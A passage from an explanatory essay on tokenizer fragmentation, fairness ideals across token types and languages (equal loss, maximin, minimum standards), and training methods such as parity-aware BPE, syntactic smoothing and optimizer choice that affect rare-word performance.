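*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best correlational evidence that rare tokens explain why some languages are served worse. The researchers tested models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. For ten models and five subjects, they compared accuracy in each language with the average number of tokens per word. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy was lower in languages whose words were split into more tokens. Twelve of the comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and in these, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 points.

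Lundin and colleagues note that the most fragmented languages also tend to have the least training text, and that they did not separate the two effects. Their results suggest that fragmentation is not the only cause of the lower scores. DeepSeek's models V3 and R1 share a base model and essentially the same tokenizer, so the questions were equally fragmented for both, but R1's training concentrated on reasoning. V3 averaged 54.0% in the African languages and R1 averaged 67.1%, and the gap to English shrank from 34 points to 23.

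Other researchers have tried to separate fragmentation from the amount of text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used two measures of how strongly a model's internal state reflects its usual assistant character in different languages. A language's share of web text predicted this even after adjustment for fragmentation. After adjustment for web share, fragmentation no longer predicted one of the measures and predicted the other less strongly. Neither measure is accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It reports a correlation of 0.455 between fragmentation and the loss of comprehension across languages, but it covers so few languages that this could be chance. The loss was larger for Xhosa than for Swahili, although both languages are in the same class for available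 resources.

Experiments that change the tokenizer give better evidence, and some show an effect. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Rust and colleagues replaced a shared multilingual tokenizer with one made for a single language. Performance improved on nearly all tasks and languages, about as much as it would have with a larger share of the training text. Meister also cites a 2025 experiment by Lesci and colleagues, in which making a string one token instead of two multiplied the probability a model assigned it by up to 17. For dialects, *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) compared parity with performance on three tasks. According to Meister, parity predicted performance on tasks that depend on grammar and word forms.

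So fragmentation probably makes models somewhat worse at a language, beyond the effect of having little training text. Post-training can also make a model worse at using some tokens, as it did with the Japanese tokens in MiniMax's model.

### A tokenizer built for equal costs

Premiums compare two languages at a time. To summarise inequality among many languages in one number, researchers borrow the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

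Gini coefficient = Σ |*c*<sub>i</sub> − *c*<sub>j</sub>| / (2*n*²*μ*)

Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is the average number of tokens that language *i* needs for a sentence, *n* is the number of languages, *μ* is the mean of the *c*<sub>i</sub> values, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of languages. If three languages need 30, 30 and 60 tokens, the differences add up to 120, the mean is 40, and the coefficient is 120 / (2 × 9 × 40) ≈ 0.17. A value of 0 means all languages need the same average number of tokens per sentence.

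*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes one step of the usual procedure to reduce this inequality. Ordinary byte-pair encoding favours languages with a lot of text because it counts pairs across the whole collection. At each step, the new version uses a small set of translated sentences to find the language with the worst compression, then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. With 30 languages and a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, while overall compression stayed almost the same.

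The starting value of 0.064 is low because the 30 languages have a fair amount of text online and the ordinary tokenizer already treated them fairly evenly. The 89% figure is therefore a reduction in a modest inequality, and it may be much harder to get a tokenizer to treat languages like Shan as evenly.

Making token counts more equal across languages did not clearly improve the models' accuracy. Foroutan and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters with the ordinary tokenizer and with a milder version of the new one, which makes half its merges in the usual way. With the milder version, accuracy rose in 14 of 22 languages, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 2, and nearly all the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers meant this as a check that the new tokenizer does no harm, and it passed. The test could have missed benefits, though, because several scores were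 close to guessing. In Bengali, the model with the ordinary tokenizer scored 24.95%, where guessing would give 25%.

Clara Meister, who shared the lead on that project, later warned in *TokEval* that fairness measures of this kind compare how many tokens languages need and do not directly measure what models can do in each language. Meister trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizers, keeping the design and training text the same within each series. In the main comparison of 29 tokenizers, the Gini coefficient was almost unrelated to how well the models predicted text in the 31 languages they had trained on. One parity-aware tokenizer had the lowest coefficient, at 0.017, but its model predicted text in those languages worse than most models with comparable tokenizers did.

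When Meister added 184 languages that the models had never trained on, models with more unequal tokenizers tended to predict better. A tokenizer specialised in a few languages splits text in an unknown language into short, common pieces, and the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. A broader tokenizer finds longer, rarer pieces that it learned from related languages. The model then assigns high probability to continuations that suit those languages, and the loss is large when these confident predictions are wrong.

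Meister offers a possible but untested explanation for the parity-aware tokenizer's poor result on the languages in training. The method gives more vocabulary entries to languages with little text, so those entries seldom appear in training and the model learns little about them. If this is right, equalising token counts across languages without adding text replaces fragmented words with rare tokens. Speakers of languages with little text would then pay less to use the model, but it would work no better for them.

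## What would it mean to do equally well on every token?

Doing equally well on every token could mean at least five things, which call for very different models. Equal loss would require deliberately making a model's predictions worse. A minimum standard on a practical task, such as copying names correctly, is much easier to defend, but it concerns how well the model serves people rather than how well it predicts each token.

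The earlier example of "cat" and "lynx" shows how much the ideals differ. "Cat" follows certain words 90% of the time and "lynx" 10%, and a perfect model has an average loss of 0.325 nats. The table shows the most accurate model that meets each ideal. *L* is a type's average loss, *E* is its excess loss, and *S* is the share of tasks involving the type that the model gets right.

| Ideal | Condition | "Cat" and "lynx" | Average loss |
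|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss | *L* is the same for every type | 50% and 50% | 0.693 |
| Equal excess loss | *E* is the same for every type | 90% and 10% | 0.325 |
| Equal success | *S* is the same for every type | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Maximin | The highest *L* is as low as possible | 50% and 50% | 0.693 |
| Minimum standard | *L* is at most 2 nats for every type | 86.5% and 13.5% | 0.331 |

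### Equal loss

Two words have equal loss here only if the model gives them equal probability, which is at best 50% each. At 50%, each word's loss is 0.693, and the average loss more than doubles. A phone keyboard that sampled its suggestions from this model would offer "lynx" half the time, although nine writers in ten want "cat".

Token-balanced loss, the measure that Pinto and colleagues used, has the same flaw as a target. It gives the perfect model a score of (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 = 1.204 and the 50–50 model a better score of 0.693. In general, the model with the lowest token-balanced loss gives each token a probability proportional to

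true probability in the context / overall frequency of the type

This overstates rare types wherever they might occur.

A model can also perform equally on every token and still perform badly. It could give "cat" and "lynx" 10% each and put the other 80% on words that never follow. Even a model that has learned nothing could give every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary the same probability everywhere, for a loss of 11.5 nats on each. The 50–50 model at least raises the probability of "lynx". The 10–10 model lowers the probability of "cat" without raising that of "lynx". This is called levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off, with no gain to the worse-off.

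In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common methods for enforcing fairness encourage levelling down. They imagine a screening program that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers improve it for Black patients as far as they can, but a gap remains. They could still close the gap by missing more cancers in white patients, which would help nobody. In a real case of levelling down, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, responded to a desegregation order by closing its public swimming pools, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971.

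Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some reductions for the better-off when people compete for a scarce resource, such as funding for college sports. Probability is scarce in this sense because a model can make "lynx" more likely only by making something else less likely. Copying names correctly doesn't involve the same competition, since a model can copy "Oyelaran" correctly without getting worse at copying "Smith".

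### The case for parity

Jakobsen and colleagues trace the usual definition of fairness in language technology to the philosopher John Rawls. Under that definition, performance should be equal unless equality would hurt the least advantaged. But *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out that Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities that benefit the worst-off, is about how well off those people are in absolute terms, not the size of the gap between them and everyone else.

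*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two people have 1 and 10 units of something, and the alternative is for both to have 1. The change would not make the worse-off person any worse off, so the definition used in language technology, read literally, calls for it. Someone who cares only about the worse-off person's level has no reason to want it.

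Kuppler and colleagues nevertheless defend equal error rates for predictions about people. They argue that people may need or deserve different amounts of help in finding a job, but the agency should be equally likely to work out the right amount for everyone. They see no good reason for anyone to face a higher risk of error because of their sex, ethnicity or education. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that this overlooks the people for whom accuracy would fall, such as the patients whose cancers the program would start to miss.

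The argument starts from the equal moral worth of human beings, which tokens do not have, but it can come close to applying to tokens. Kuppler and colleagues also want equal error rates for people with different true outcomes, such as jobseekers who will find work and jobseekers who will not. A token type is an outcome in this sense, because it is the answer the model has to predict. Someone wrote each "lynx", and a defender of parity could say that this person had as good a claim to a correct prediction as the people who wrote "cat".

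The model cannot distinguish these writers before the word appears, because their texts are identical up to that point. Any probability it adds to "lynx" for the one writer who wants that word is therefore lost to the other nine. Groups of people, by contrast, often differ in something the model can detect, such as the dialect of a question, so a single model may be able to serve all of them well.

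### When groups differ in difficulty

Even between groups of people, unequal error rates can be misleading. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) illustrates this with courts that detain defendants before trial if their risk of violent crime is above 25%. In data from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If these figures reflect real differences in risk, a larger share of Black defendants will be above the threshold, including a larger share of those who would not have reoffended. Their false positive rate will be higher even if every risk estimate is correct and the court applies the same threshold to everyone.

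This is the problem of infra-marginality. How a court treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, shows whether it holds two groups to the same standard. But an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold.

Equalising the false positive rates would take a threshold of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these the other way round, but its discussion only makes sense in this order.) White defendants would then face a stricter standard, while Black communities would suffer more of the crimes committed by high-risk people the court released. Corbett-Davies and Goel could also equalise the rates by degrading the predictions for Black defendants until they were barely better than chance. This weakens the common argument that parity gives developers a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors.

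Holding all tokens to one standard would mean giving each its true probability, though their losses would still differ. A word with a 10% chance would get 10% whether it is rare or common.

Some defenders of parity hold a narrower principle that allows for this. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a model is unjust if its developers could improve it for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They count infra-marginality as a mitigating factor and training on data that reflects past injustice as an aggravating one, and they expect more of a large technology company than of a small contractor. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A difference in this ratio between groups is, in her view, a reason to suspect unfairness but not unfair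 in itself. Similarly, a gap in performance between common and rare tokens is at most a reason to look for a cause.

### Equal excess loss

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate the avoidable part of a gap between groups from the rest:

gap in error = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

Noise is the error that even the best predictor would make with the same information. Bias comes from the limits of the chosen kind of model, and variance comes from which examples happened to be in the training sample. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected error on both only if it is given more information or makes additional errors. Their proof does not cover cross-entropy loss, but "cat" and "lynx" follow the same pattern.

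Comparing excess loss removes noise from the comparison. A perfect model has equal excess loss because its excess is zero on every type. But a model that gives "cat" 45% and "lynx" 5%, and puts the other 50% on wrong words, also meets the standard because its excess is 0.693 on both. Low excess loss on every type is therefore a better goal than equal excess loss.

To check this directly, a developer would need the lowest possible loss on each type, which nobody knows for real text. Chen and colleagues warn that noise is hard to estimate when the inputs are complex, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) makes the same point about classifiers in general. A developer can still compare two models on the same text, because the noise is the same for both, but the comparison does not show how much excess loss is left.

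More training text can reduce the part of the gap that comes from variance, but only more information in the context can reduce the part that comes from noise. For example, a sentence about tufted ears makes "lynx" much easier to predict.

The true probabilities are not neutral either, because they describe the text that exists, which depends on who got to publish. If few Nigerian newspapers are online, Yoruba surnames will be rarer in web text than among the people who use a chatbot, and a model with no excess loss on web text will reproduce the imbalance. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar problem with crime data. Police may arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, so a model that predicts arrests perfectly can still be wrong about who commits crimes. A developer could use users' requests as the standard instead, but the people who use the chatbot most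 would dominate that data.

### Equal success at a task

A developer could instead ask whether a chatbot copies "Oyelaran" from a request as reliably as it copies "Smith". The request contains the name, so the chatbot could copy every name perfectly, and equal scores wouldn't require doing worse on any of them.

If the test is guessing the next word, even a perfect model would do worse on rare words, because it would never choose "lynx". No single task suits every word, either. Copying is a good test for surnames and explaining is a better one for medicines, but neither is much use for testing "the". A developer who wanted a model to do equally well on every token would have to find out what people need it to do with each kind of word, and write tests for each.

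A model can also score equally well on two tokens even if its errors on one do more harm. For example, a chatbot might leave out the name of one medicine when patients need it, and just as often recommend another to patients who should not take it. The dangers of these two errors could be very different. Mittelstadt and colleagues make this point about diagnosis, where one group may suffer from missed illness and another from needless treatment, even though accuracy is the same for both.

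### The best result for the worst-off type

Maximin requires a developer to choose the model whose highest loss on any type is as low as possible. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule to groups of people and shows that it never leaves any group worse off than equal error rates would. If the best model with equal errors is wrong 20% of the time for every group, the maximin model is wrong at most 20% of the time for each group, and perhaps less often for some.

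This advantage disappears for "cat" and "lynx". Maximin gives both words 50%, because raising one above that would push the other below it. Applied to excess loss, however, maximin picks the perfect model, because any departure from the true probabilities gives one of the words a positive excess.

Prioritarianism is a milder rule that gives extra weight to the worst-off without ignoring everyone else. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) treats maximin as the extreme case, in which the worst-off get infinite weight. If each "lynx" counts double, the model with the lowest weighted loss gives the word a probability of 18%. If each counts nine times, the probability is 50% again.

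Maximin also ignores everything except the worst case, so it often ranks two systems equally even when one is clearly better. In a 2021 competition for search systems, 83% of the entries tied when scored by their worst result, according to *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024). Leximin, the usual fix, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst, and so on. In a model's vocabulary, the types with the worst results are probably leftover fragments that training hardly touched, and the next few thousand may be much the same. A developer who followed either rule would spend a lot of effort on strings nobody uses.

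The training would also take a lot of compute. Diana and colleagues repeatedly increase the weight of the groups with the most errors and fit a new model each time. With *K* groups and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they guarantee a result within ε of the best possible after ln(*K*) / (2ε²) rounds. For 100,000 token types and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 576 rounds, and nobody will pre-train a large model that many times. Developers can adjust the weights during a single run, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

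### A minimum for every type

A minimum standard sets a level that every type must reach and permits any inequality above it. Philosophers call the corresponding view of justice sufficientarianism, since it holds that everyone should have enough. Diana and colleagues' version for groups minimises overall error while keeping each group's error below a ceiling.

A ceiling on loss still distorts predictions. With a limit of 2 nats, "lynx" needs a probability of at least 13.5%, which raises the average loss slightly, from 0.325 to 0.331. A limit of 0.5 is impossible, because each word would need at least 61% and the total would exceed 100%. Setting a minimum accuracy on a task avoids this. For instance, a developer could require a chatbot to copy every surname correctly in at least 99% of requests. MiniMax's rule of at least 20 training examples per token set a minimum for the training data,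 which made good results more likely but did not guarantee them.

Mittelstadt and colleagues favour this approach, which they call levelling up. They tested it on census data with a program that predicts who has a high income. The usual method for equalising the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income raised the share for women and lowered it for men. Setting a minimum share instead could raise the share for women to the level the usual method reached, without lowering it for men. Levelling up to full equality reduced overall accuracy more than the usual method did. The researchers ran this demonstration on the training data to keep the curves clear, so the results on new data might be messier.

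The main weakness is that someone has to choose the minimum. Kuppler and colleagues call such thresholds somewhat arbitrary and note that sufficientarianism sets no limit on inequality above them. If the standard is 95%, a person whose name the chatbot gets wrong once in 20 letters has no grounds for complaint, even if it never misspells "Smith". Mittelstadt and colleagues think it is an advantage that developers must set the minimum openly, because the usual methods also trade some people's errors against others' without anyone having to justify the trade.

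### What goes wrong when types are the unit

Any ideal that compares token types depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one tokenizer keeps "Oyelaran" whole, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 8,000, for a loss of 9 nats. Another tokenizer splits it into "Oy", "el" and "aran", with probabilities of 1 in 400, 1 in 5 and 1 in 4. These multiply to the same 1 in 8,000, so the model predicts the name equally well. But the type with a loss of 9 nats no longer exists, and many other words contain its pieces, which the model may predict easily there, so the token gap narrows with no change for any user.

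Splitting a word into several tokens can even make a model handle it worse, as Ovalle and colleagues found with the pronoun "xe". Scoring whole words instead of tokens removes most of the problem, at least in languages that put spaces between words.

Scores for rare types are also unreliable. Suppose a chatbot copies every name correctly 90% of the time, and a developer tests 10,000 names once each. About 1,000 names will score zero and the rest 100%, so the "worst-off" names will just be the unlucky ones. Diana and colleagues show that the reliability of a maximin result depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. Testing each name 100 times would narrow the margin of error to about 6 percentage points. Repeated testing is practical for copying, because a program can generate the requests, but nobody can generate more natural text containing a word that people hardly ever write.

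Counting types equally also gives an advertising phrase from a spam site the same weight as "the". A developer could weight the types by importance instead, but would then have to ask whom each type is important to.

### Tokens and people

A model can do equally well on every token and still do worse for some groups of people. Suppose "done" occurs 1,000 times in a test, 950 times in standard English with a loss of 2 and 50 times in African American Vernacular English with a loss of 6. Its average loss is 2.2. If every other token also averages 2.2, the model does equally well on every token, yet its loss on "done" is three times as high for speakers of the dialect. A model can also do much worse on rare tokens without doing worse for any group, if all groups use rare tokens equally often and the model predicts each group's tokens equally well.

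Equality between people also has limits. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that equal accuracy is hard to measure and would not be enough for equal justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about being treated worse than one ought to be. Ms Oyelaran could make the second kind of complaint if a chatbot misspelt her surname, even if it misspelt everybody's. A minimum standard directly addresses that complaint, while parity addresses only the first kind.

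A developer concerned with fairness to people would choose groups and tasks first, and use tokens to find likely problems. Rare surnames, for example, could be grouped by origin to provide enough tests for a reliable score. But *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) points out that the usual maximin formula protects the worst-off group while averaging over the people within it. A chatbot could copy Yoruba surnames correctly 99% of the time on average and still get "Oyelaran" wrong every time, so the developer would also have to test individual names.

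## Must a model get worse at common words to get better at rare ones?

A model does not always have to get worse at common words to get better at rare ones. Larger models, more training text and some newer training methods improve both. Other choices help one group at the other's expense. The best documented is enlarging the vocabulary, which helps common words and hurts rare ones.

### What a larger vocabulary does

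Chung and Kim trained a model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, on about 40 billion characters of educational web pages. They varied the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 entries and tested each version on separate text. They scored whole words, not tokens. Then they repeated the experiment with more than four times as much text, and again with a model of 450 million parameters. The table shows the average loss with the smallest vocabulary and with the largest:

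| Experiment | 2,500 most common words | 20,000 rarest words | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 4.07 → 3.98 | 11.18 → 13.40 | 3.179 → 3.136 |
| The same with more text | 3.85 → 3.74 | 10.20 → 11.79 | 2.991 → 2.941 |
| 450 million parameters | 3.77 → 3.68 | 9.69 → 12.76 | 2.989 → 2.888 |

In the first experiment, the typical probability of a rare word fell from about 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 660,000, but the overall loss still improved because rare words count for so little in it. If the 20,000 rarest words together made up one word in 10,000, a rise of 2.2 nats on them would add only 0.0002 to the overall loss. A measure that counts every word equally would show the model getting worse, because the average loss over these 22,500 words rose by nearly 2 nats.

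The larger vocabulary reduced the model's own errors on common words and increased them on rare ones. The unpredictability of language explains none of this change, because the chance that a certain word comes next does not depend on how a program splits the text. A perfect model would have almost the same loss on each word with either vocabulary.

The increase occurs because a small vocabulary cuts a rare word into short pieces that the model has seen in many other words, while a large one uses longer pieces that the model has seldom seen. The gain on common words is harder to explain, because the smallest tokenizer already kept nearly all of them whole. Chung and Kim attribute it to a larger vocabulary making the text as a whole simpler. They estimated the size to which 46 billion bytes of text could be compressed using only the frequencies of its tokens, and this fell from 10.74 billion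 bytes to 10.16 billion as the vocabulary grew.

The comparison also favours the larger vocabulary because each entry adds two vectors, which gives the model more parameters. Based on the network's dimensions, the model with 196,000 entries has nearly 390 million parameters in total, against 122 million for the one with 24,000. When Chung and Kim narrowed the network so that a model with 49,000 entries had about as many parameters as the smallest model, its overall loss was 3.563, far worse than 3.179.

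Doubling the learning rate also achieved most of the improvement without enlarging the vocabulary. With the smallest vocabulary, it lowered the overall loss to 3.141, compared with 3.136 for the largest vocabulary at the original rate. Chung and Kim do not report how this affected rare words.

In the two larger experiments, the penalty for rare words shrank from 2.2 nats to 1.6 with more text but grew to 3.1 with more parameters. Because these changes had opposite effects and all the models are small, the figures are a poor basis for estimating the penalty in a commercial model.

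### Why benchmarks reward common words

The same 2,500 words make up 76% to 78% of the tokens in three tests of science knowledge and everyday reasoning, and about 72% in a fourth. Average accuracy on such tests rose with vocabulary size, for example from 54.7% with 24,000 entries to 55.4% with 49,000. Chung and Kim argue that this overlap explains why lower loss on common words leads to better scores.

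The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because these words make up about three quarters of almost any English text, and counting words does not show which of them determine the answer. For example, most of the words in "Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis?" are common, but a model that did not know "photosynthesis" would have little basis for an answer.

The benchmarks consist of the same kind of English as the training text, so they share its skew toward common words. Calling the larger vocabulary "better overall" on the basis of these benchmarks assumes that a word matters only as much as it is common, which people who call the token gap unfair dispute. A test of how well the models copy uncommon surnames might reverse the ranking.

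Chung and Kim mention one task, machine translation, where the ranking seems to change. Earlier research by Zouhar and colleagues found that translation results were worse when the token distribution was more uneven. Chung and Kim suspect that rare words are the cause, because the two languages share so few words, but they did not test this.

### Getting the benefit without the imbalance

The abstract on the conference page for Chung and Kim's paper summarizes the finding as "sharper frequency imbalance helps", but the full paper attributes the benefit to the lower complexity of the text. The difference matters because text can be made simpler without adding so many rare tokens.

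SuperBPE is a variant of byte-pair encoding that allows merges across spaces once the vocabulary has reached a chosen size. It can then add common phrases such as "of the" as single entries, where the ordinary method would keep adding rarer and rarer words. Chung and Kim compared tokenizers with 200,000 entries each. The best SuperBPE version compressed the text to 10.03 billion bytes, against 10.21 billion for the ordinary tokenizer, and had a less skewed distribution. In its developers' own tests, models that used SuperBPE averaged 43.8% on benchmarks, against 39.8% for models with the ordinary tokenizer. These models probably avoid the penalty, but nobody seems to have published their loss on rare words, which would confirm it.

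A larger model is another way. Chung and Kim compared models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo-2, using a word list compiled from a trillion words of web text. Rare words here are the last 10,000 on the list, which occur about once in 100 million words:

| Models | Common words | Rare words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion → 7 billion parameters | 3.01 → 2.55 | 4.99 → 4.93 | 1.98 → 2.38 |
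| OLMo-2, 1 billion → 7 billion parameters | 2.60 → 2.20 | 4.27 → 4.19 | 1.67 → 1.99 |

The larger models did no worse on either common or rare words, but nearly all of the improvement went to common words, so the gap widened. Someone who judges fairness by the gap would have to call the larger models less fair. Going back to the smaller models would be levelling down, because it would narrow the gap by making performance on common words worse without improving it on rare ones.

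### Sharing the learning signal among similar words

Other researchers have tried to improve how models handle rare words directly. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues, 2024) starts with a way to measure whether word frequency misleads a model. It uses BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one. In one pair, "Grace's piano teachers are known" is correct and "Grace's piano teachers are replied" is not. "Known" is also the more common word, so a model that just preferred common words would get this pair right by luck.

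The researchers ranked the pairs by how much more common the differing words are in the correct sentence, then compared the two ends of the ranking:

frequency bias = accuracy on the third of pairs where frequency helps most − accuracy on the third where it helps least

Standard models trained on the same small dataset had a bias of up to 13.7 percentage points. FreqBLiMP puts rare words in both sentences of a pair, so it instead tests whether a model can handle rare words when frequency favours neither answer.

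To reduce the bias, Diehl Martinez and colleagues changed what the model learns from each word. Ordinary training rewards only the word that actually occurred. Syntactic Smoothing gives that word a share 1 − α of the reward and divides the rest among words that occur as the same parts of speech:

share for another word = α × (its similarity to the correct word / total similarity of all other words)

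When "cat" occurs, "lynx" gets a little of the credit because both are nouns. Suppose a vocabulary has 2,000 equally similar nouns, a fifth of the tokens in the text are nouns, and α is 0.5. A noun that occurs once in a million tokens then gets 0.5 from its own appearance and about 50 from the appearances of other nouns. The method can therefore teach a model that an unfamiliar word is a noun, but it can teach it very little about what the word means.

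They tested this on a small model that fills in missing words, trained on about 10 million words of mostly simple English:

| Training | Frequency bias | BLiMP accuracy | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 71.4 | 69.6 |
| Equal shares for all words, α = 0.2 | 5.5 | 73.2 | 70.1 |
| Equal shares for all words, α = 0.5 | 2.7 | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Syntactic Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 2.9 | 73.2 | 69.7 |
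| Syntactic Smoothing, α = 0.5 | −0.2 | 72.1 | 67.2 |

Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that their method can remove the bias without harming general language understanding. That is mostly right, but the version that removed the bias completely scored 2.4 points lower on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Label smoothing, an older technique that gives all words equal shares, removed most of the bias without using grammatical information.

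A bias score can also fall because a model gets worse on pairs where frequency used to help. We can estimate how much this happened by assuming that accuracy on the middle third of pairs stayed the same. On that assumption, setting α to 0.5 raised accuracy by about 6 points where the correct sentence has the rarer words and lowered it by about 4 where it has the more common ones. Setting α to 0.2 also raised accuracy by about 6 points on the first group but lowered it by less than 1 on the second, so 0.2 looks like the better setting.

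The method deliberately trains the model towards the wrong probabilities. If "cat" should have 90% and "lynx" 10%, a model that perfectly matched its training targets at α = 0.5 would give them roughly 45% and 5% and spread the rest over other nouns. That adds about 0.69 nats to the loss on each word. Grammar tests don't detect this because they only measure which of two sentences the model finds more probable. The researchers also tried reducing α to zero during training to make the final probabilities accurate, but much of the bias came back, with final scores between 5.2 and 7.4.

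### Leaving irrelevant tokens alone

Turumtaev looked for the cause in the pushes that a rare token receives whenever it is the wrong answer. The remedy, called thresholding, ignores a wrong token during a training step if

probability of the wrong token < probability of the right token × *e*^(−margin)

With a margin of 1, the cut-off is 37% of the right token's probability. If the right token is "Bobby" at 40% and "Bob" has 45%, training still pushes "Bob" down, but it doesn't push down "cat", which has 0.01%. The rule depends only on the model's current probabilities, so it doesn't require counting token frequencies.

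The table compares results on the main text with those on the imitation language, which makes up 2% of the sentences. Accuracy is how often the model's first choice was the right character.

| Training | Accuracy, imitation | Accuracy, main | Perplexity, imitation | Perplexity, main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.5% | 51.9% | 10.65 | 5.04 |
| Margin 1 | 37.1% | 53.0% | 17.30 | 9.33 |
| Margin 1, rescaled afterwards | 37.1% | 53.0% | 9.54 | 5.13 |
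| Margin 1, rescaling built into training | 34.6% | 52.4% | 10.46 | 5.24 |
| Margin 0.6 with separate vectors, rescaled afterwards | 48.7% | 52.7% | 6.17 | 5.15 |

Perplexity rises while accuracy improves because training stops lowering a wrong character's probability once it is below the cut-off. In the worst case, the 129 wrong characters could each keep 37% of the right one's probability, which would leave the right one with only 2% even though it ranked first. Rescaling raises every probability to the same power, about 2 for a margin of 1, and then scales them to add up to one again. This shrinks the small probabilities most and leaves the ranking unchanged. Turumtaev chose the power that gave the best perplexity on the test text, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

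Adam keeps moving a token's vector for a while after the corrections to it have stopped. The vectors in the last row are stored separately so that Adam can skip tokens that have no new correction.

In the best version, accuracy on the imitation language rose by 17 points, while perplexity on the main text rose from 5.04 to 5.15. For a real language, that improvement would easily justify the loss. But the imitation language is English in different symbols, so every character has an exact counterpart in the main text, and the model learned to place many of these pairs close together. Yoruba characters don't have exact counterparts in English text. Most of the gain in perplexity also disappeared when Turumtaev built the rescaling into training.

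### Training methods that learn the tail faster

The clearest cases of improvement on both common and rare words come from optimizers, the procedures that turn corrections from the data into changes in a model's parameters. Muon, the newer alternative to Adam, takes the correction for a whole table of parameters, separates it into independent directions, and applies them all with equal strength. Frequent facts tend to produce stronger directions than rare facts do, so equal strength gives rare facts more influence.

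*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* tested this with questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in the training text far more often than others. A model with 160 million parameters learned the frequently mentioned people almost perfectly with either Muon or Adam, but it learned the seldom mentioned ones faster and more evenly with Muon. On ordinary web text, a model of that size had an overall loss of 3.57 after 10,000 steps with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. In this experiment, then, the model did not get worse at common facts in order to get better at rare ones. However, the experiment tested rare facts rather than rare words, and the researchers still used Adam for the token vectors.

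*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports one of two experiments that measured rare tokens directly. In it, Muon narrowed the gap between frequent and rare tokens in a collection of simple stories, compared with both Adam and plain gradient descent. The experiment measured this gap on the training text after 100 passes through it, so, as with the weight decay experiment, the result may reflect memorisation more than language learning.

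Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, trained a small GPT-2 on WikiText-103 and tracked the training loss on the rarest 5% of tokens. With plain gradient descent, this loss rose throughout the experiment while the loss on the other tokens fell. With Adam and Muon, the loss on the rare tokens jumped at first and then fell.

Lezane and colleagues also offer a theory of the delay. Early in training, an optimizer improves the majority's results whatever the minority looks like, and they calculated upper limits on how long this phase can last. If the minority's influence on the loss is ten times weaker, the limit becomes about 100 times longer for gradient descent but only ten times longer for simplified versions of Adam and Muon. They caution that a smaller upper limit does not prove that a method is faster on any given problem. Switching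 optimizers is appealing in practice because a developer can do it without knowing who or what the minority is.

Kar's finding that Adam can underestimate rare tokens is compatible with this, because it concerns the final probabilities, not how quickly the model learns. Adam learns rare tokens sooner than gradient descent but may then settle on probabilities that are too low, whereas gradient descent would settle on the right ones given enough time.

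Kar tried two variants of Adam that prevent the bias. In one, the estimate of past corrections never fades, and in the other, the whole vocabulary shares a single estimate. Both variants removed nearly all of the bias and lowered the loss on new data from 3.60 to 3.50. The predicted probabilities of common tokens fell only by the small excess the bias had added, and ended up within 2% of the tokens' true frequency.

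The bias depends on how much text the model is trained on at each step. At a common setting of Adam, a batch of 4,096 tokens puts every token rarer than about 1 in 80,000 at risk. With 4 million tokens per batch, the threshold is about 1 in 80 million. The risk is therefore greater when someone adapts a finished model to a small set of texts, such as a clinic's records, than during the original training.

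### Which trade-offs are forced

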